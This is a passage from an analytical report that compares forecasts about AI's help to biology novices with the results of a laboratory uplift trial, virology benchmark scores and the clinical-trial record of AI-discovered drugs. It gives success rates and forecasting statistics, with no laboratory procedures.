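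Other figures from the same survey are slightly stronger evidence that virologists forecast worse than the other groups. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 of the 77 participants would include no virologists less than 2% of the time. However, the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary, and patterns noticed after the fact look stronger than they are. The virologists probably did forecast worse, but the survey can't show whether their knowledge of laboratories misled them or they knew too little about forecasting.

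### What the participants came to believe

No sample of the public predicted the trial's results, so the participants' own opinions are the trial's closest evidence on lay judgment. Over the weeks, opinions of AI fell among participants who had it and rose among those who didn't. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration throughout, so the AI users' opinions did not fall simply because they had a worse time.

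Neither group was in a good position to judge how much AI helped. People without AI had learned how hard the work was and could easily imagine that AI would have solved their problems. People with AI had seen it make mistakes, but they couldn't know how they would have done without it. They got further than the other group at nearly every step, so they may have become too pessimistic about AI. An experiment that fails because of bad advice is easier to notice than a day saved by good advice.

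Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, takes this as a reason for caution in a 2026 post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The trial's results depended on both what the models could do and how well novices could use them, so people who are better at using AI might gain more. But the trial could also overstate how much AI helps in practice, because the participants had a working laboratory and all the materials they needed, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project.

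### The same models on computer-based tasks

AI helped novices much more with problems that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no science background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, with or without AI.

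After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but that number is a ratio of odds.

The models were largely the same as in the laboratory trial, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why AI multiplied success by about 3.5 on the test and by perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory. The kind of work must explain much of the gap, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how they measured success. A novice can get full marks on a test by copying a correct answer from the model without understanding it, but in a laboratory the novice still has to turn the answer into a physical result, and one mistake can spoil days of work.

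On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without it and 22.2% for experts without it. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may explain part of their disadvantage on the other three.

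Models alone often outscored novices who had help from the same models. On the molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice as much as the novices with AI. The novices may have rejected good answers or asked the wrong questions. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In a laboratory, however, deferring to a model is a mistake when the model is wrong, as it often was in the Active Site trial.

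The only benchmark on which AI didn't help was a virology design task for which both groups had received the key scientific paper. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI didn't help because participants had no need to search for the paper. If so, a good part of AI's value to novices on other tasks may come from finding the right information.

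Participants in the study also rated their confidence in their answers, and both groups were badly overconfident. When they said they were 100% sure, their average score was about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. In the laboratory, by contrast, AI users lost confidence in the models as the weeks went by. This is probably because novices can see that something went wrong when their cells die, whereas a wrong answer on a test looks much like a right one.

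### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Biosecurity researchers have argued for years about whether a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a beginner with good instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have both studied how weapons programmes and laboratories work, regard this lack as a lasting barrier, partly because teams hold some of the knowledge collectively. Vogel sat on the trial's advisory board. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale says in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for the best.

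Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey think the tacit knowledge barrier is overrated, as do scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak object that people use the term for any know-how an experiment requires. They also think the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience for protection is risky.

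The cell culture result is hard to explain if a lack of hands-on skill holds novices back. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people traditionally learn both from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. Hong and colleagues say this was better than they had anticipated, although the 53% they assumed when planning the trial was almost exactly right. Novices did much worse at molecular cloning, which includes a good deal of computer work. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of those failures to bad advice from the models, which weakens the case that a lack of manual skill was to blame. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

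But the novices' success at cell culture doesn't prove that tacit knowledge is unnecessary, because they had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and people acquire tacit knowledge through repeated practice. The trial shows that many beginners can pick up enough of it for this task in a few weeks without a teacher. Videos probably helped. Written instructions may fail to convey a technique that people can readily learn from YouTube. The dispute is therefore partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. One side means knowledge that text can't convey, while the other is asking whether a determined person could acquire it anyway.

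The trial also provides little evidence about the knowledge that teams share, because participants worked alone in a laboratory that somebody else had set up and stocked. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could accept every number in the trial and still hold that a weapons programme would fail for lack of an experienced team. Zhang and colleagues' study is even less relevant to this point. They suggest that AI may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", but their participants only worked on a computer, so the study provides evidence about expertise but not about hands-on skill.

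Automation could make the question less important. According to Turner's *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026), scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. The person making the request needs less practical skill, but people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations covered only work with DNA and RNA, not cells or animals. Turner notes that the researchers did not measure how much the system would help a novice.

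### Revised risk estimates and the next trial

Parry and colleagues surveyed their 77 forecasters again three months after the first survey, and 65 responded. By then, the forecasters knew the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

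The estimates also moved closer together. The trial's result may not be the only reason, because respondents had also seen each other's forecasts. People who learn that they are far from the group often move towards it, whether or not the group is right.

The change was small considering how wrong most of the forecasts had been. One reason is that respondents didn't think the risk depended heavily on novices. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it was 1.3%. That is close to the 1.25% that the median expert gave in an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey for a world in which AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza. A fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the risk, so forecasters must expect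 much of it to come from other sources, such as laboratory accidents or people who already have the skills.

The forecasters expect little from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group is 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 are between 6% and 7.5%, and half of those for 2030 are between 8% and 15%. Before the result came out, they had expected 27% from the 2025 models.

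This looks like an overcorrection, at least for 2030. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 13%, so the result is a poor basis for a precise forecast. Molecular cloning was one of the two hardest core tasks, and the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found there. AI can also change a lot in five years. However, virus production was about as hard as cloning, eight weeks is a short time for a beginner, and better advice won't by itself improve anyone's manual skill.

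As of November 2026, no one appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The first trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. In his post for METR, Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, separate from the tests that companies run before each release. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, rather than money, since a leading biology benchmark can cost even more.

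However, a repeat of the same size would reveal little about whether success rates had risen as forecast. With 77 people in the AI group, the 7% forecast for 2026 means about five successes and the 11% forecast for 2030 means eight or nine, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. A larger trial would help. Forecasts for each task and step would also help, because more people succeed at those and a smaller improvement would be detectable.

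## Forecasts compared with AI scores on biology tests

Forecasters overestimated AI in the laboratory trial, but on tests, AI has reached given scores sooner than most of them predicted. The evidence from tests is also more current, because researchers can run an existing biology benchmark on a new model within days. The laboratory trial needed eight weeks of bench work and covered only the models of mid-2025.

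### What biology benchmarks measure

The main forecasts about AI and virology concern the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its developer, SecureBio, describes it as 322 questions on practical work with viruses, such as isolating a virus, growing tissue or working out why an experiment failed. Many questions include images. SecureBio left out openly hazardous material and general molecular biology methods.

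The VCT is meant to cover tacit knowledge. A written question can test whether someone recognises a problem in a photograph or knows a trick that most protocols omit, but not whether they could do the procedure without contaminating the sample. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a new language model, therefore treats the VCT as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a biological project from start to finish.

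Experts score about 22% on the full VCT and 21.1% on the questions without images. These scores may be low partly because SecureBio's multiple-response format requires an answer to include every correct option. If a question has five statements and any combination of them could be true, a random guess is right one time in 32, compared with one time in five on an ordinary five-option multiple-choice question.

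ProtocolQA is a simpler test, made up of multiple-choice questions about written laboratory procedures. It is part of LAB-Bench, a question set from the research organisation FutureHouse. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* rates the VCT as much more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench, partly because the VCT targets practical tacit knowledge.

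### Scores in 2026

The best models now outscore every human expert whom SecureBio has tested on its four knowledge benchmarks. The table shows three of them. The GPT-5.5 figures come from a pre-release version that SecureBio tested in April 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures come from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers a model that OpenAI released to selected organisations in June.

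| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 52% | 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56% | 60% |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53% | 68% |

AI does not lead on every biology test. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.3-Codex model, from early 2026, scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, below an expert baseline of 54%. Newer models may have closed that gap.

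Small differences between scores mean little. In SecureBio's second report, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio. This implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%, six points higher than its pre-release version. Refusals also make scores harder to compare. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. Its rank depends on whether refusals count as wrong answers, and the questions it answered may have been easier.

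"Better than every expert" is also a strange standard, because SecureBio often gives each expert only some of the questions. If 30 experts each answer 12 questions and have a 22% chance of getting each one right, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will score 50% or more by luck. This may explain why OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists in April 2025, yet no OpenAI model beat every individual expert until GPT-5.5 a year later.

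### When forecasters expected AI to match virologists

The median forecast for the VCT was at least four and a half years too late. In a July 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments, when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected this after 2030, according to the abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. If that means 2031 or later, the forecast was more than five and a half years too late. AI reached the threshold only months after the respondents answered.

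This error was large, but part of it may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. The researchers measured how well teams of virologists do on the test only after collecting the forecasts, so respondents had to guess the humans' score as well as the models'. Someone who correctly predicted o3's score could still have given a date after 2030 if they expected a top team to score 80%. People who know how capable virologists are in their own laboratories might easily overestimate how well they would do on the test.

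Respondents probably underestimated AI too. They expected it to reach most of the other abilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but the institute thinks that models probably already perform well on long-form questions about biological threats, which is one of those abilities.

### What the experts thought a high score would mean

Respondents to the same survey also estimated how such abilities would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, which would mean about one such epidemic every 330 years if the risk stayed constant. When experts assumed that AI had matched the top virology team by early 2026, the median rose to 1.5%, or about one every 67 years. Several other abilities raised it by a similar amount, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

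These two figures are consistent only if the experts thought that AI was unlikely to match the team so soon. Take an expert who held both median views. Let p be the chance they gave to AI matching the team by early 2026, and r the risk they saw if it did not. Then:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be below zero, p can't be above 20%. If p is 10%, r is about 0.17%. The expert's low overall estimate therefore depended on expecting slow AI progress, and the expert should have raised it to about 1.5% after learning that o3 had already met the condition.

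Later forecasters do not seem to have reasoned this way. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after August 2025, when the VCT result was already public, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the forecast. The two surveys had different respondents, and some people in the second may not have heard about the VCT result, while others may have known about it and decided that a test score matters less than the earlier experts assumed.

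People who imagine that AI will match top virologists by early 2026 may also imagine that it will be much better at everything else by then. Their 1.5% estimate would then describe the risk in a world of very rapid AI progress rather than the effect of reaching one score. It would not apply if AI reached that score without the wider progress.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines tests of what AI can do with historical cases and expert judgment, because the tests alone don't show how much the overall risk of an attack rises. SecureBio likewise calls the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question in its *2025 in Review*.

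Safeguards also affect the link between AI's abilities and epidemics. The median expert's forecast was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safety rules and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. An expert could therefore be badly wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about the number of epidemics.

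### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Forecasters have also underestimated AI scores on tests outside biology. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

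| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no event and each percentage as a single forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for experts. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. These failures aren't independent, because all four results depended on language models improving quickly, and anyone who misjudged that was likely to be wrong about all of them.

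The superforecasters did worse than the experts here, but across all 38 questions that the institute could score by 2025, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The typical forecaster in either group did not beat a simple rule that assumed no change or one that continued the existing trend. The institute says these rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Members of the educated public did far worse than both groups.

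Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In a survey from late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results. A commenter pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecasts were still much too low, but a result that depends on so few problems exaggerates how much AI had improved.

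### A biology question in the 2025 survey

The only biology item in Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high". The median forecast among the 421 forecasters was a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The review contains no biology benchmark.

Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model would be rated "high" if it helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters correctly thought new kinds of threat were unlikely. Epoch AI concludes that they were wrong to doubt that models could help non-experts, and that GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition.

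The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because OpenAI decides its own ratings and can raise one as a precaution, without proof that novices achieve more with its models. The laboratory trial used slightly older models and found at most modest help. Forecasters who gave 30% get a poor Brier score of 0.49, but some of them may have been right about novices and wrong about how OpenAI would apply its rules.

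Epoch AI also compares the result with a study from earlier in 2025 in which it says superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift. This is probably the VCT study, but that study's result was a model's score when working by itself, not uplift, which is how much AI improves what people achieve. Forecasters later overestimated uplift in a real laboratory.

### Experts and superforecasters on biological risk

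Superforecasters also expected less danger from engineered diseases than biorisk experts did. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives both groups' median forecasts through 2100, as they stood at the end of the 2022 tournament. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from a natural pathogen | 1% | 0.85% |
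| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from a natural pathogen | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Biorisk experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen. But only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, compared with 73 superforecasters. The institute had also recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so they may have been more worried than most people in the field.

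The experts' forecasts of specific events were less alarming than their overall estimates. They expected 3.4 biological attacks with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, while superforecasters expected two. For attacks with more than 100,000 deaths, the experts' median was zero, while superforecasters expected about 0.2. Experts also expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory leaks than superforecasters did. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates to the ways a disaster could happen, or that experts were thinking of other causes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The specific and overall forecasts also cover different periods, so the experts may have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

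The institute found almost no link between forecasters' accuracy on the questions it could score and their beliefs about long-term risk, so the experts' smaller errors on AI test scores are little reason to trust their views on that risk more.

### Why the two errors run in opposite directions

The same person can underestimate AI on tests and overestimate it in a laboratory because the two forecasts depend on different things. A forecast of a test score depends mostly on how fast AI improves, and many people expected it to improve more slowly than it did. A forecast of laboratory results also depends on how much a correct answer helps someone do the work. People who expected 27% of novices to finish the core tasks with AI seem to have overestimated that help, as well as how many novices would finish without AI.

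A simple model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a project has ten steps, AI gives the right advice for each step 80% of the time, and a novice with the right advice carries out a step correctly 80% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps is (0.8 × 0.8)¹⁰, or about 1%. With perfect advice, the chance rises only to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. The model is too pessimistic because real novices can repeat a failed step, but repeating steps takes time and the trial lasted only eight weeks.

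The experts' own scores are another reason not to equate test results with laboratory skill. Practicing virologists score about 22% on the VCT. In their own work, they can look things up, ask colleagues and try again, and they mostly face problems they have seen before. If someone can score 22% and be a competent virologist, a model's score of 54% isn't enough to conclude that the model could turn a beginner into one.

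When Parry and colleagues asked about the trial, AI had already overtaken virologists on written tests, years earlier than most forecasters expected. People who had just learned that they had underrated AI could reasonably have raised their expectations of it in general, including how much it would help novices doing lab work. This may have contributed to their overestimating the trial's results. Nobody has tested this explanation, and few people are likely to have answered both surveys.

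In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who underestimated AI's test scores also expected too much of two physical technologies. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper than it was. Perhaps people underestimate progress in software and overestimate how quickly physical technologies will follow.

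But the pattern does not hold for all practical effects of AI. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers can start paying for software as soon as it is useful, but biology experiments still have to wait days for cells to grow. Forecast errors in biology may therefore depend on whether an effect requires physical work, rather than on whether it is measured in a test or in the real world.

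### Do tests understate what AI can do?

Some people object that question-and-answer tests make AI look less useful than it is. A biologist with a real problem can describe it in detail, ask follow-up questions and report whether the first suggestion worked. Models can also search the literature, run software and check their own work.

SecureBio's other assessments support this objection. When it asked GPT-5.6 Sol to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's specialists also questioned the model at length and concluded that it gave experts meaningful help, although its limited judgment meant people still had to be involved. In an earlier assessment, they gave GPT-5.5 a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that largely matched those in a real study that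 was unpublished at the time.

The main reply is that people using AI interactively can also fail to get much of the information a model can provide. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI often scored lower than the models did alone. Participants in the laboratory trial could ask follow-up questions for eight weeks and still gained little. SecureBio's tasks for models with tools also take place entirely on a computer, so success at them does not show whether a good design would lead to a working sample.

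This reply is convincing for novices but much weaker for experienced biologists, who can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills to use good advice. AI may well help them more than its test scores suggest. No published laboratory trial appears to have measured AI's benefit to experts, so nobody knows yet whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate that benefit.

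## Forecasts compared with AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

The laboratory trial left out experienced biologists and chemists, but drug companies employ them, so the companies' results with AI are evidence about that group. Drugs discovered with AI have so far passed phase 1 trials more often than usual and phase 2 trials about as often as usual, and very few have reached phase 3. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). IntuitionLabs is an AI consultancy for the life sciences, so it has little reason to play down the field's successes.

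Nobody randomly assigned chemists to work with or without AI, so AI-discovered drugs can only be compared with other companies' drugs, which may differ in many ways besides the use of AI.

### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Neither the FDA nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of trials, records whether a company used AI to find a drug, so every count of AI-discovered drugs depends on the definition used by whoever is counting. AI can identify a target, usually a protein involved in a disease. It can design a molecule that acts on a target, whether or not AI found that target. It can also suggest a new use for an existing drug, which is called repurposing.

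Three drugs show how much the definition matters.

| Drug | Did AI find the target? | Did AI design the molecule? | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, for lung scarring | Yes | Yes | In phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | No | Disputed | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Baricitinib, for COVID-19 | No, but AI suggested the new use | No | Approved in 2022 |

Rentosertib meets the strictest definition of an AI-discovered drug. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI systems identified the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and another generated the molecule.

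Zasocitinib is harder to classify. The trade press calls it AI-designed, as in BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. But IntuitionLabs traces it to work that Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger began around 2016 with a physics-based method, which calculates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Biologists already knew the target, and Bristol Myers Squibb won approval in 2022 for Sotyktu, which acts on the same one. Someone who reserves "AI" for systems that learn from data could reasonably exclude zasocitinib from the list of AI-discovered drugs.

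In early 2020, BenevolentAI, a British company, used its software to search for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19 and identified baricitinib, an arthritis pill. The FDA approved baricitinib for COVID-19 in 2022. The number of approved AI-discovered drugs is at least one if repurposing counts, and zero if AI must have found the target or designed the molecule.

Estimates of how many AI-discovered drugs are in trials vary for the same reason. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an industry tracker that counted about two dozen in late 2023 and more than 173 in early 2026, a sevenfold rise. But Jayatunga and colleagues' 2024 paper, the first systematic tally, found 67 in trials in 2023. Measured from that figure, the rise would appear to be less than threefold.

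### How often drugs usually succeed

The natural starting point for a forecast about a new drug is the rate at which drugs usually succeed in clinical trials. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade association, and its partners published one of the largest datasets on these success rates in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), which covers 9,704 drug programmes.

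| Stage | Share that move on to the next stage | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52.0% | 2.3 years |
| Phase 2 | 28.9% | 3.6 years |
| Phase 3 | 57.8% | 3.3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 90.6% | 1.3 years |
| From the start of phase 1 to approval | 7.9% | 10.5 years |

Multiplying the success rates of the remaining stages gives a starting estimate of a drug's chance of approval. That chance is about 15% for a drug entering phase 2, 52% for one entering phase 3, and 91% for one under review. The success rate is lowest in phase 2, which is usually the first real test of whether a drug works.

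Other sources give somewhat different overall success rates. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* cites 13.8%, and IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* reports 10.8% for 2023. The datasets cover different years, and a drug tested for three diseases may be counted once or three times. A forecaster can reasonably start with a success rate between 8% and 14% for a typical drug entering phase 1.

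Success rates vary more by type of disease than by dataset. The 13.8% figure combines a 3.4% rate for cancer drugs with a rate about six times higher, 20.9%, for all other drugs. Around half of the studies in Jayatunga and colleagues' tally were of cancer drugs. An even mix of cancer and other drugs would have an expected success rate of about 12%, so the focus on cancer makes the tally only slightly harder to compare with the industry as a whole.

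### The first tally

*The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 75 AI-discovered drugs had entered human trials since 2015. The count comes from Jayatunga and colleagues, who searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies, meaning companies that built their research around AI from the start. They defined "AI-discovered" broadly, including vaccines, repurposed drugs and drugs aimed at targets that AI had found.

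By the end of 2023, 24 of the AI-discovered drugs had phase 1 results and 21 had succeeded, a rate of about 87%, compared with a historical average of 40% to 65%. Ten had phase 2 results, and four of those had succeeded.

The phase 1 success rate is unlikely to be due to luck. With 21 successes out of 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 68% to 97%, which is entirely above the historical range. The phase 2 result, four successes out of ten, is compatible with a much wider range of true rates, from about 12% to 74%.

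Jayatunga and colleagues considered the 40% success rate in phase 2 typical, but PitchBook, an investment data company, treated it as an improvement on an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. Even if the true rate for AI-discovered drugs were 29%, at least four of ten drugs would succeed about a third of the time. Researchers would need roughly 140 phase 2 results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 29%.

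### What passing phase 1 shows

Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and clears it, often in healthy people, so success is weak evidence that the drug works.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI has improved the design of molecules, which phase 1 mostly tests, but not the choice of targets, which phase 2 tests. PitchBook suggested instead that better targets might explain the phase 1 results. That is possible, because acting on the wrong protein can cause harm, but better targets should help most in phase 2, where AI-discovered drugs have shown no clear advantage.

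The companies' choice of projects could also explain the high rate. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A company that modifies a familiar kind of molecule to hit a familiar target should do well in phase 1 with or without AI. A fair comparison would use conventional drugs of the same kind, because the historical average includes many riskier ones.

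Another weakness of the data, which *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out, is that many of the outcomes came from the companies themselves rather than from independent registers. Companies announce successes more readily than failures. If they had quietly dropped six more drugs after phase 1 and the researchers had missed them, the true success rate would be 21 out of 30, or 70%, only a little above the historical range.

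Success in phase 1 can also mean either that a drug appeared safe or that it moved on to phase 2. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had a favourable safety profile in phase 1, but its developers stopped work on it anyway. It therefore counts as a success only by the first standard. The industry rates in the table above use the second, so a tally of AI-discovered drugs that used the first would make them look too successful by comparison.

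Even if the phase 1 advantage is real, most AI-discovered drugs would still fail. Raising the phase 1 success rate from the usual 52% to 87.5%, with the other rates unchanged, would increase the chance of approval from about 8% to 13%, which would be a big gain for the industry.

### The tallies of 2026

A newer and more careful comparison also found this advantage. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes an analysis of small drug companies by the research arm of IQVIA, a health data company. In the most recent three years, 75% of these companies' AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage over programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few programmes had finished phase 3 to compare.

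This analysis improves on the first tally because IQVIA compared companies of similar size and its analysts verified that each programme had really used AI. But it doesn't address the objection that AI companies choose easier projects. In most of the programmes, AI designed a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew, and only a minority used AI to find the target. Roland also warns that the group is relatively small. The two studies covered different companies and used different definitions, so the drop from 87% to 75% doesn't mean that AI-discovered drugs are getting worse.

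An equal success rate in phase 2 is somewhat more favorable to AI than it appears. Roland makes a good argument that if AI only helped weak drugs pass phase 1, a larger share of AI-discovered drugs should fail in phase 2. A company that gets more drugs through phase 1 and loses the usual share in phase 2 ends up with more drugs in phase 3.

But success rates across the industry did not change from the year before. The IQVIA Institute found that trials took longer overall and that the gap between one trial and the next grew by three months.

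The newest count of AI-enabled drugs comes from Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues, in *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, they found 117 such drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2, and these counts include drugs that failed. Jayatunga and colleagues had found ten phase 2 results more than two years earlier, so the two groups must have counted differently. By either count, the field is more than 100 phase 2 results short of the roughly 140 needed to detect a moderate improvement.

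### Drugs that failed

DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Exscientia, the British company that designed it with a Japanese partner, said the early research had taken less than 12 months, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. The partners abandoned the drug two years later. CAS, a provider of chemical data, lists it as one of the first three AI-designed molecules in human trials, all from Exscientia. Exscientia also abandoned a second, the cancer drug EXS21546, because it doubted that any dose would be both safe and effective.

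Several later drugs were safe but didn't clearly work. BenevolentAI tested a skin treatment for eczema on 91 adults and reported in April 2023 that it hadn't reduced itching or inflammation enough to meet the trial's goals. The company then cut 180 jobs. Recursion tested REC-994 for a disease of the brain's blood vessels. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the drug was safe but that there was little evidence it worked. However, IntuitionLabs reports that the abnormal growths shrank in half of the patients on the high dose, compared with 28% of those on a placebo. Recursion still dropped the drug in May 2025.

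AI-discovered drugs can also be dangerous. Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in a phase 1 trial.

These widely reported failures aren't evidence that AI makes drugs worse. About half of all drugs don't advance past phase 1, and about seven in ten of those that reach phase 2 don't advance past it, so a field with more than 100 drugs in trials should have dozens of failures. People who expected AI to end this pattern of failure were too optimistic.

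### The drugs closest to approval

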